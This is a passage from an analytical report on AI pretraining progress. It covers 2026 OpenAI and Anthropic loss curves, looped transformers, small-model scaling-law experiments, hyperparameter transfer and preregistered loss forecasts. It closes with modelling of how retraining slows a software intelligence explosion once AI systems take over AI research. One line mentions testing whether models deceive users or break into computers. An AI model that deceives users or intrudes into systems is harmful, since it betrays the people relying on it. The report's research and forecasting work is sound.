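gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the simplest account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. It dates from around March 2026, close to METR's bend. gw adds that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before that. On this view the company fixed its problems and applied the research it had been unable to use. It then caught up on compute in a few quick steps. The interval between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra was five or six months, and outsiders usually guess that a frontier run takes three or four, so there was enough time. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks METR should have included it as the explanation for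 others to beat.

From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.040 a year, nearly twice METR's early rate and a quarter of its later one. Research could have advanced at that even pace throughout, with OpenAI's largest models failing to benefit until 2026. If so, the recent rapid decline should end once OpenAI has used up the stored research and spare compute. The unreleased November model shows no sign of this so far. Its loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, a drop that would take more than two months even at the new rate.

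A lasting speed-up in research would look the same so far. Kaplan expects AI to keep making AI researchers more productive, and if it has already done so at OpenAI, the steep slope could continue. Better training data could also explain the slope, because Patel and Han found that in their small models, better text had saved far more compute than better recipes. All three explanations could be true, but gw's has the most direct support, because a senior OpenAI executive described the accumulation before anyone outside the company had seen the loss curve.

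### Anthropic's loss

On 4 December Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that the two companies use different test texts and different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and was still 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced its release on 9 November.

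Both companies released models in March 2023, April 2026 and November 2026, so the two are easy to compare. The value for GPT-5.5 is approximate because it is based on Mowshowitz's remark that the model scored about the same as GPT-4.5.

| | March 2023 | April 2026 | November 2026 | Share of the fall after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, about 0.91 | GPT-5.5, about 0.88 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.761 | about 80% |
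| Anthropic | Claude 1, 0.313 | Mythos Preview, 0.250 | Fable 5.2, 0.237 | 17% |

The loss of Anthropic's released models fell only slightly faster after April, by about 0.022 a year compared with 0.020 before. The rate roughly doubles only if the comparison includes a model with a loss of 0.225 that Anthropic was using internally in November. This fits METR's view, as Techkoll reports it, that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026 but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. That also supports gw's account, since a company that had kept improving its pretraining would have had less to catch up on.

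Larger training runs probably don't explain much of Anthropic's progress. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP. That limit is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. According to 机器之心's summary of Kaplan's argument, the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning behind those models still need a lot of compute.

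Anthropic's figures also show some of the delay before release. In August the company had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, but it released nothing that good until Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Meanwhile, it had internal models with losses of 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The next improvement may take longer to appear, because Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

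### A change of slope made of steps

Although laboratories test new methods in stages, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall several times faster within a few months, so staged testing evidently doesn't guarantee a constant rate of progress. The tests determine which methods are ready for a frontier run, but they don't affect whether the chips are available or the large run works. If a company approves new methods for two years but can't use them in a much larger model, its next successful run will include two years of gains.

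METR's straight lines also don't show that loss falls in steps. It can fall only when OpenAI pretrains a new model, and several releases can share one pretrained model, as GPT-4o and o1 may have done. If OpenAI got from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in three equal steps, each would have lowered loss by about 0.04, slightly more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and about half the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's 2026 record looks more like several fairly large steps in quick succession than like a single discovery arriving all at once, which would have produced one step much larger than the rest, with ordinary progress before and after it.

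General measures of ability show even less of a break. METR found no matching bend in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested a reason, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly moves, as happened with the first reasoning models. OpenAI's progress has come from this skill and from lower pretraining loss, in proportions that have varied over time. For the overall trend to stay straight while pretraining sped up, either gains from this skill must have slowed or lower loss must have begun to raise scores on these tests by less. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

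### The looped transformer in GPT-6 Astra

The Information, a technology news site, has reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that sends its data through the same layers several times. An ordinary transformer with 96 layers stores 96 sets of parameters, while a looped one might store 24 and use each of them four times. The looped network does about as much computing per token with a quarter of the layer parameters.

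The design is almost as old as the Transformer. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied the same layer repeatedly and let the model set the number of passes for each token. Its looped model scored 0.9 BLEU points higher on English-to-German translation than an ordinary Transformer with about as many parameters. The design did not become standard in large language models. One likely reason is that a looped model has less room to store facts than an ordinary model of the same depth but takes as much compute to train.

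Interest in looped models revived in 2025, after reasoning models had shown that computing for longer helps on hard problems. Looping lets a model do this without writing more text. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (February 2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues found that looped models had a higher loss than ordinary ones trained with equal compute, yet did about as well on reasoning problems. The same month, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues described a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Users could make it loop more times on difficult questions.

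The largest open experiment of that year came in October. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, describes models of 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. On many tests they matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. Training was unstable with eight passes through the layers, so the team reduced the number to four. Training the larger model with four passes took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than GPT-3 took but about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

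If The Information is right, the lag depends on which experiment counts as the first successful test.

| Starting point | Date | Time until GPT-6 Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformers | July 2018 | about 8 years |
| Looped model with 3.5 billion parameters | February 2025 | 19 months |
| Looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens | October 2025 | 10 months |

By the definition used for the other methods, the delay was about eight years. Laboratories probably had little reason to want a looped model for most of that time, so the 19 months since the first open one with billions of parameters are a better measure of how long scale-up takes. OpenAI must also have chosen the design well before the release, by about March or April 2026 if pretraining took three or four months and the later stages took at least two. It may have begun its own tests long before the open experiments.

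Looping probably didn't start the fall in OpenAI's loss. METR's bend comes in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra's release, so looping could have caused it only if an earlier model used the same design. Looping could have contributed later, when most of the fall seems to have happened. But in the comparison by Saunshi and colleagues, looping raised loss at equal compute, so it would help OpenAI only if it worked better at OpenAI's scale or if OpenAI spent more compute on each parameter.

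OpenAI has confirmed the losses, and *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the company describes a steep acceleration in 2026. The report of a looped design comes from The Information. Attributing any of the fall in loss to that design would require comparing a looped model with an ordinary one trained on the same text with equal compute, and OpenAI's chart contains no such pair.

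## How small a reliable test run can be

Laboratories could skip some larger test runs if they could trust very small ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), from Meta and New York University, argue that researchers can learn more from tiny models than most of them believe. Earlier studies found scaling laws unreliable for models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. The team attributes this to poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate.

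### Thousands of tiny models

The team trained one Llama-style design at seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, each about twice as large as the last. It trained every model on 32 tokens per parameter. For each run, software picked seven settings at random from wide ranges, such as 0.00001 to 0.1 for the learning rate. The team tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest.

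It then took the best losses at each size and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The fit used only the four smallest sizes, up to 34 million parameters. The team kept the 268-million-parameter models, which took about 64 times as much compute each, for the final test.

The quality of the law depended mainly on how many combinations the team had tried.

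| Combinations tried at each size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Clear, but weak at extrapolating |
| 256 | Accurate |

With the full search, the law predicted the loss of the 268-million-parameter models with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. At four or five characters per token, that is about 0.014 nats per token, the usual unit of loss. On the first section's invented curve, an error that size equals a 10 percent difference in compute at that scale. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of each run also helped, cutting the squared error by 98 percent, but the team could recognize the law without it.

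Small models need so many tries because good settings are rarer for them. About 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. To have a 95 percent chance of at least one such result, a researcher needs about 37 tries at the smaller size and about 9 at the larger. Even a result that close may be poor, because 0.1 bits per character equals about 0.3 in ordinary loss, and most new methods reduce loss by far less.

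Lourie and colleagues trace this to the number of independent ways to get the settings wrong, which they call the effective number of hyperparameters, γ. In their results, γ falls from about two in the smallest models to one in larger ones. If we ignore random variation between runs, the expected gap between the best of M tries and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ). Ten times as many tries therefore cut the gap by a factor of 10 when γ is 2 and 100 when γ is 1. They calculate that 14 tries with γ = 1 are as good as 100 with γ = 2 or 858 with γ = 3.

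Small runs take so little compute that a laboratory can use them for a thorough search. If it increases the training text in proportion to the model's size, compute rises with the square of that size, so one run takes as much compute as 256 runs of a model a sixteenth as large. But the search has to save more compute than it uses. Trying 256 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes takes about five times as much compute as one 268-million-parameter run, though less than a tenth as much as the 64 runs the team did at that size. The big savings would come from predicting much larger models. The largest in this study took only about 10^19 FLOP, tens of millions of times less than Grok 4.

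### Two curves that cross

Careful tuning matters most when a new method starts out worse but improves faster. On the first section's invented curves, the old method (A) has a loss of 1.5 + 2·C^(−0.1) and the new method (B) has a loss of 1.5 + 2.4·C^(−0.12), with C in units of 10^18 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, method A | Loss, method B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.500 | 3.900 | +0.400 |
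| 10^19 | 3.089 | 3.321 | +0.232 |
| 10^20 | 2.762 | 2.881 | +0.119 |
| 10^24 | 2.002 | 1.957 | −0.045 |
| 10^26 | 1.817 | 1.763 | −0.054 |

A laboratory that stops testing at 10^20 FLOP sees B do worse in every test. But B's deficit roughly halves with each tenfold increase in compute, and the curves cross at about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. A laboratory that fits both curves could correctly choose B for its frontier run before any test shows it ahead.

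That choice is easy to get wrong. Suppose the laboratory knows A's curve and the floor exactly, and draws B's curve through B's results at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP.

| Error in B's measured loss | Where the curves seem to cross (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10^21 |
| 0.01 too high at 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 0.10 too high at both sizes | about 10^25 |
| 0.10 too high at 10^20 only | about 10^34 |
| 0.10 too high at 10^18 only | 2 × 10^21 |

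An error of 0.01, which could come from the random order of the training text, doubles the compute at which B seems to catch up. Bad tuning can cause larger errors. A team that tests B with settings chosen for A might easily make B's results 0.10 worse at both sizes, and would conclude that B is barely worth using at 10^26 FLOP. If the tuning is bad only in the larger test, B seems not to catch up at any scale a laboratory could reach. If it is bad only in the smaller test, B's curve looks steeper than it is, and the laboratory expects too much from B.

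### Errors grow with distance

Lourie and colleagues also worked out how a mistake in one test affects a forecast. For four sizes, each double the last, their formula simplifies to a short rule. If the floor is known, a small percentage error in the excess loss at the largest size grows by a factor of

0.7 + 0.3k

where k is the number of further doublings to the target model. A 1 percent error at 34 million parameters becomes 1.6 percent at 268 million, three doublings away, and 3.7 percent at 34 billion, ten doublings away. With an exponent of 0.1, as on the invented curve, a 3.7 percent error in excess loss amounts to a 1.4x error in compute.

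Nobody knows the floor in practice, which makes long forecasts worse. When the team fitted separate laws to different samples of its own runs, 128 at each size, the laws made similar predictions near the data but gave very different floors. At a large enough scale, a comparison between two methods depends almost entirely on their floors, which are badly estimated.

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on a real question, whether a Transformer should apply normalization before or after each layer's main computation. The original Transformer applied it after (post-norm), while modern ones apply it before (pre-norm). Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. The team fitted curves for both designs at 4 million and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. All these runs together used about as much compute as five runs of a billion-parameter model.

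Pre-norm did better over the range the team tested and was easier to tune. Beyond that range, pre-norm is predicted to stay ahead if both designs are assumed to have the same floor, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if each has its own. The team chose pre-norm, judging that the curves are most reliable near the data and that a design nobody can tune is of little use. That choice was right, but the team already knew the answer. A laboratory testing a new idea would have to make the same judgment without knowing the answer, and might want a larger run to be sure.

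*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), a study of hundreds of published models, found that models close in size to the target generally give the best forecasts. This is a reason to keep some of the larger test runs.

### Carrying settings up from a small model

Hyperparameter transfer also shortens the ladder. The laboratory tunes a small model thoroughly, then uses the results to calculate settings for a large one without another search. The best-known method is maximal update parametrization (μP), which *Tensor Programs V* (2022) applied to this problem.

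Each number a layer produces is a sum over all its inputs, so making the network 16 times wider gives the sum 16 times as many terms. AdamW moves every parameter about the same distance at each step, and many of those moves push the sum in the same direction, so one step can change the layer's output 16 times as much. A learning rate that suited the small model will be far too high. With AdamW, μP compensates by dividing the learning rate for the layer's weight matrix by 16. If the best rate is 0.008 for a network 256 units wide, it is 0.0005 for one 4,096 units wide.

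μP adjusts the starting values of the parameters for the same reason. As *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) explains, the aim is to keep the typical size of a layer's outputs, of their gradients and of each change to them constant as the network widens. The best learning rate for the small model, before this adjustment, then stays the best for the large one.

*YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes a small open model whose developers tuned a version with 50 million parameters, then found that training was unstable with the same settings at full size. They then adopted μP, which adjusts settings mainly for model size. But a frontier run is also much longer than a test. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that μP works mostly early in training, and that longer runs also need a different weight decay.

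Other researchers fit a formula to the best settings in their small runs. Marin, an open laboratory at the nonprofit Open Athena, did this for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives the rule as

learning rate = 0.0876 · T^(−0.346) · H^(−0.345) · √B

where T is the number of training tokens, H is the network's width and B is the number of tokens in a batch. For 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and batches of 46.1 million tokens, the rate is about 0.00076. Doubling the length of the run lowers it by 21 percent, and so does doubling the width. This rate is for the parts of the model that use Adam. The matrices, which use a variant of Muon, get a rate 13/3 times as high.

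A more ambitious approach is to predict the final loss from all the settings at once. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes a language model that does this after training on public records of pretraining runs. Its errors were 20 to 40 percent smaller than those of a Chinchilla-style law, which ignores most settings, and it worked for runs with up to ten times more compute than any in its training data. Lourie and colleagues tried simpler formulas, but none fully described how the best settings change with size.

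All of these methods reduce the tuning needed at the larger sizes, where each try takes the most compute. They work best for changes that don't affect the relevant parts of training. Muon changed the size of the updates, so Moonshot had to find its own way to match their size to AdamW's.

### Choosing training text with small models

Lourie and colleagues restrict their advice to changes in the model or the training method. If two models trained on the same text have the same loss, they usually have about the same abilities, whatever their design. This doesn't hold when the training text differs, so a laboratory comparing datasets also has to look at test scores, which are harder to predict.

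*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, measured how often tests on small models correctly identify the better dataset. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination of collection and size. They averaged scores on ten multiple-choice tests and compared all 300 pairs of collections.

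The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the winner at 1 billion for about 80 percent of the 300 pairs. Guessing would get half of them right. Each smaller run used about 2 percent as much compute as a billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 collections took little more than half the compute of one full-size run. Many of the roughly 60 wrong predictions were probably between collections of nearly equal quality, where picking the worse one makes little difference.

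The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the models at one size. In principle a curve should do better, because a ranking at one size can't show a crossing, where one collection overtakes another as models grow. Crossings seemed common in the data, but the team found it hard to tell them from noise. Two models with a billion parameters each, trained on the same collection, could differ by several points on a test, since the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some collections.

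Changing what the team measured in the small models helped more. A small model may get every programming problem wrong, yet assign a higher probability to the correct solution after training on better text. The team could use these probabilities to predict more than 80 percent of the choices on five tests, including the HumanEval programming problems, with 0.01 percent of the compute of the full-size model. This didn't work for two mathematics tests, and some other tests were hard to predict at any size.

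Tuning can also make small runs misleading. Researchers usually train a small model on each dataset with identical settings to make the comparison fair, but settings that suit one dataset may not suit another. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* reports that even minor changes to the settings can change which dataset performs better. DataDecide used a fixed rule to choose the settings for each model size, so some of its wrong choices of dataset may have come from tuning and not from a real difference between small and large models.

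### Forecasts published in advance

A fitted curve is more convincing if its makers publish the forecast before the run ends. Marin has done this several times, first with Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Marin reports in the model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* that it predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2 percent from runs with 300 times less compute. To keep the training settings right as compute increased, it combined a μP-style rule with a correction for longer runs. The learning rate falls to about a fifth when the training data grows from 2.5 billion tokens to 600 billion.

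Marin then changed the recipe and trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, again with about 10^23 FLOP. The published forecast was a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The result was within 1 percent of that, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026).

On the invented curve at 10^23 FLOP, a 0.2 percent error in the loss corresponds to a 1.07x difference in compute, and a 1 percent error to a 1.4x difference. The Delphi forecast was accurate enough to show the effect of a method that saves 1.2x. The second forecast might not have been, though it was accurate enough to judge the new recipe as a whole. That recipe was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's, but the speedup on Marin's chips was only 3.6x. Forecasts of loss can't reveal this kind of shortfall, because it comes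 from how well the hardware runs the new design.

The 535-billion-parameter model is Marin's largest test so far. By the usual formula, it took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much as either earlier model. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the laboratory published a forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of test text. About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that the loss was matching predictions and that training was going "almost boringly well". Pretraining ended on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule.

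Forecasts of test scores don't extend as far beyond the test runs as forecasts of loss. Below about 10^21 FLOP, Delphi's models scored close to chance on the main tests, so the team predicted the probabilities the models gave to correct answers and then converted these to scores. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted scores directly, but only for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to make the forecast. By contrast, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

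### Do big discoveries need big experiments?

How much laboratories could gain from better forecasts depends on whether researchers can discover important methods through small tests. In the 2025 Epoch AI article cited in the first section, Josephson concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If that is right, a laboratory can't find the next major advance by running more small tests.

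Critics reply that major advances have been demonstrated in small runs. The three largest in Josephson's survey were the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention. Researchers presented all three with experiments of around 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of what a frontier run uses today, and may have first noticed the benefits in runs 5 to 100 times smaller. The smaller of the 2017 translation Transformers was trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and beat the best earlier system.

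The critics also object to Josephson's main test case. Multi-query attention gave no gain in the Chicago team's experiment, but the team measured training, and the method is meant to save memory when people use the finished model. An engineer can calculate that saving without training anything, so only the effect on the quality of the answers needs a test. For example, a model with 60 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, which stores each key and each value as 128 two-byte numbers, uses about 2 megabytes for every token in the text, or 197 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. If the heads in each layer share one set of keys and values, it uses 3 gigabytes.

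More generally, the critics argue that small tests can be useful even when a gain changes with scale, as long as it changes predictably. Method B in the table loses every test up to 10^20 FLOP, but a laboratory with accurate curves could still predict that it will win at larger scales.

The critics are right about where these three ideas were found. But they admit that the three may be unrepresentative, since large single advances are probably the easiest to spot in small experiments. They also accept that today's versions of these methods may owe something to larger experiments, and that the methods laboratories now keep secret may be less predictable. Forecasting the size of a gain is also harder than detecting it. Modest changes to the exponents in Gundlach and colleagues' study changed its estimate of the total gain more than 70-fold. Someone with those curves in 2017 could have known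 that the Transformer was better, but not whether the gain justified rebuilding a company's software.

### How close to the frontier tests must be

Some participants in the debate guess that laboratories typically prove a new method in a test run that uses at least 1% of the final run's compute. One of them did not work at a frontier company and admitted having no first-hand evidence. The public cases fit this guess fairly well.

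| Final model | Largest known earlier test | Final compute relative to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Marin, 535 billion parameters | 129-billion-parameter model | about 25x |
| Kimi K2 | Moonlight | about 30x |
| SmolLM3 | Full-size model, 100 billion tokens | 110x |

These cases show what laboratories choose to do, but not that smaller tests would have failed. Marin had already forecast a run 300 times larger than its tests, and it would probably have trained the 129-billion-parameter model anyway, as a useful product.

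Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, has warned that a laboratory that keeps improving its methods at one scale may drift away from what works at a larger one, and will find out only when it does a big run. However, laboratories still use Transformers and mixture-of-experts in models trained with more than a million times as much compute as the first models that used them. If methods had to be tested near the frontier, most past discoveries should have stopped working by now. One possible explanation is that old gains last, but each new one takes more compute to find and confirm.

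Tom Davidson argues from history that new methods don't need near-frontier tests. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so there is enough computing for fewer experiments of nearly that size than there was ten years ago. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold, then after six years the supply is enough for only a sixty-fourth as many runs at the frontier. If such runs were essential, progress in methods should have slowed, but Josephson reports that Davidson sees no sign that it has.

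One reply is that companies run these experiments, and their budgets have grown along with their models. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 tests at a thousandth of full scale for half the cost of the final run. The industry as a whole may run fewer such tests and share less of what it learns, but each leading company can run as many as before.

Davidson's side replies that the largest runs have also taken a growing share of each company's own computing, up from far less than 10 percent at OpenAI in 2015. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, which is some evidence of a rise. But that would still have left the company more than nine times as much for everything else, enough for thousands of tests at a thousandth of full scale.

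Steady measured progress also doesn't rule out a shortage of large experiments. If the Transformer's advantage has grown with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found, measured progress could have continued at the same pace even while researchers made fewer new discoveries. The forecasts by OpenAI and Marin are better evidence that companies could manage with fewer large experiments, at least when the next model resembles the last.

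### Which steps a laboratory could skip

Better prediction would help most in the middle stages of scale-up. In the second section's invented example, the team spent 10 days testing single ideas in small models, 30 days testing the survivors in larger ones, 60 days on bundles and 100 days on the frontier run. If well-tuned small runs gave reliable curves, the team could skip the 30-day stage. It could also replace the 60 days of bundle tests with small-model checks for conflicts between methods and one 20-day rehearsal of the full combination. The whole process would then take 130 days instead of 200 and use about 30 percent less compute, before counting the extra tuning.

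Marin already does part of this. To choose the mixture of text for its 535-billion-parameter model, it sorted its data into 200 groups by topic and quality. It then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from each group's share of the mixture (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). Those runs don't depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough chips can do them all at once.

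The rehearsal is harder to give up, because a forecast assumes that training works as intended. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model had far more sudden jumps in loss than its 8-billion-parameter one, according to Marin's review of the run. Two more faults appeared near the end, when the team lowered the learning rate and switched to better text. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes them as contamination from a stored mathematics dataset and a flaw in how the software shuffled the training text. The team had to fix both and repeat that stage. Muon's growing parameters and GPT-4.5's summation bug also became apparent only in longer or larger runs. A good forecast can expose such faults sooner, but that saves time only when something goes wrong.

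Forecasts don't shorten the frontier run itself. Marin's predictions were on target, but its largest model still needed about 11 weeks of pretraining. Post-training follows, and *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) explains its difficulties, such as a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning. Marin was finishing Snowball, a smaller model, at the start of September 2026 and released a first version eight weeks later. Safety tests also need the finished model, since loss doesn't show whether a model will deceive its users or break into other computers.

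As with GPT-4.5, even the 70 days saved in the invented example would make the release earlier only if the chips were free to start the frontier run early.

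## Whether a delay makes progress smoother

Muon took less than ten months to reach a very large model, and some of the methods in GPT-4.5 took about two years. If every discovery waits equally long, the delay doesn't make progress more gradual. Each jump happens later but is just as large.

### Many small ideas or one large one

Suppose a laboratory finds one idea a month for a year, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2x. If the gains multiply fully, the total is 1.2^12, or about 8.9x. A second laboratory finds only one idea that year, in month 6, with a gain of 8.9x. Each laboratory releases a model every six months.

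| | First release | Second release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve small ideas, no delay | 3.0x in month 6 | 3.0x in month 12 | 8.9x |
| Twelve small ideas, nine-month delay | 3.0x in month 15 | 3.0x in month 21 | 8.9x |
| One large idea, no delay | 8.9x in month 6 | no gain | 8.9x |
| One large idea, nine-month delay | 8.9x in month 15 | no gain | 8.9x |

Let G(t) be the logarithm of the total gain from all ideas found by month t, and U(t) the logarithm of the gain already in use. If every idea waits d months, then

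U(t) = G(t − d)

A constant delay d shifts the curve to the right without changing its slope or the height of its tallest step, so neither a nine-month nor a nine-year delay would make progress smoother.

A fixed delay also does not smooth out irregular progress. If large ideas turn up at random, once a year on average, 37 percent of years have none and 26 percent have two or more. If small ideas turn up at random, 12 times a year on average, a typical year's gain is between about 5x and 17x. A nine-month delay changes neither pattern, but it gives the laboratory some warning, because its staff may know about a coming jump months before customers see it.

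### What does spread a jump

Unequal delays can spread out a burst of ideas. Suppose the first laboratory finds all 12 of its ideas in a single month. If they all wait nine months, they reach users together as one 8.9x jump. If the waits range evenly from six to 17 months, one idea is ready each month, and two releases six months apart gain about 3x each. Real waits vary this much, but they can also bunch ideas, as when a laboratory saves two years of research for one frontier run.

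Unequal delays can't spread out the gain from a single idea in the same way. If several companies adopt the idea at different times, the industry's average model improves more gradually, but the performance of the best available model still jumps when the first company uses the idea at full scale.

Using an idea in a smaller model first can split the jump into smaller steps, if the smaller model is large enough. Suppose the 8.9x idea works equally well at every size, and the best existing model uses the old method.

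| Compute of the new model, relative to the old best model | Performs like an old-method model with |
|---|---|
| 1/30 | 0.3x the compute |
| 1/10 | 0.9x the compute |
| 1/3 | 3x the compute |
| 1 | 8.9x the compute |

A laboratory that releases the third model and then the fourth turns one 8.9x jump into two steps of about 3x. The first two models don't beat the old one, so they don't change the record, although users may notice that they can get nearly the same quality for much less money. Moonlight, for example, used about a thirtieth of Kimi K2's compute, so even a 2x gain from Muon could not bring it close to a model of K2's size.

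The gains from some methods arrive gradually even without staged testing, because they grow with compute, as the Transformer's did. Delaying such a method makes progress less smooth.

### Retraining when AI does the research

So far, the dates of the discoveries have not depended on when models come out. That changes once AI systems do much of the research, because a late model also postpones the discoveries it would have made. A delay can then change the shape of the progress curve as well as shift it later.

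The feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research may not yet be strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Using a generous figure from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, they put the actual increase at about 9 percent.

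In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note he describes as rough, Tom Davidson asked how retraining would affect a much stronger feedback loop. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems have taken over AI research and improve AI software faster and faster, even without more chips.

The note's simple analysis starts from the number of times software must double before the pace of improvement doubles. Davidson's median guess for this number, N, is about five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. If each round of progress also includes retraining, five doublings halve the research time, but the whole round takes half as long only if training time halves too. The laboratory can halve training time by using one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute, which takes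 half as long on the same chips. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

If S is the level of software, starting at 1, and the pace of progress doubles with every N doublings of S, then the growth rate of S is g·S^(1/N), where g is the initial rate. S becomes infinite after a time of N/g. Real software would reach some limit first, but this time is a convenient measure of how fast the model accelerates. Retraining replaces N with N + 1, which multiplies the time by (N + 1)/N, an increase of 20 percent when N is five and 100 percent when N is one. Retraining therefore slows the most explosive scenarios the most, making them somewhat less sudden.

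Davidson's spreadsheet models give much longer delays. They begin on the day AI takes over the research, just after a 100-day training run of 10^29 FLOP. Software is doubling about once a month at that point, roughly ten times as fast as when Davidson wrote. In one spreadsheet, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half of the computing power goes to research and half to further training, and a better algorithm helps only later training.

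The AI's old training slows its improvement for some time. By day 60, each new operation does as much good as four of the original ones, but the AI's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold, and by day 100 only 2.5-fold. In the model, the AI's research productivity rises in step with that total, so discoveries made in the first two months do little to speed up the next ones.

The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinite. The third column multiplies the second by (N + 1)/N, as in the simple analysis.

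| N | No retraining | Simple analysis | Spreadsheet, 30-day first run | Spreadsheet, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | n/a | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With N at 3, the simple analysis adds less than two months. The spreadsheet adds 11 months if the first run takes 100 days and five months if it takes 30. Some of that extra time probably comes from the smaller research budget rather than waiting, since retraining takes half the computing power.

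The spreadsheet makes another assumption that is generous, which is that the AI keeps its original training and adds to it. If the laboratory instead had to start again from nothing on day 60, with half its computing power and a fourfold gain in efficiency, it would need 50 days just to match the model it already had.

### How long the first run takes

The two analyses differ mainly because they assume different lengths for training runs when the explosion begins. The simple analysis assumes that laboratories halve the length of a run each time the pace of software progress doubles. By the time progress is ten times faster, a run that once took 100 days takes about ten. The spreadsheets begin at that faster pace with a run of 30 or 100 days, so training is a much larger obstacle in them.

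As Forethought explains, the simple analysis applies if AI takes over research gradually and laboratories shorten their training runs along the way, while the spreadsheets apply if AI takes over suddenly and nobody has prepared. Retraining slows later progress more when the takeover is more sudden.

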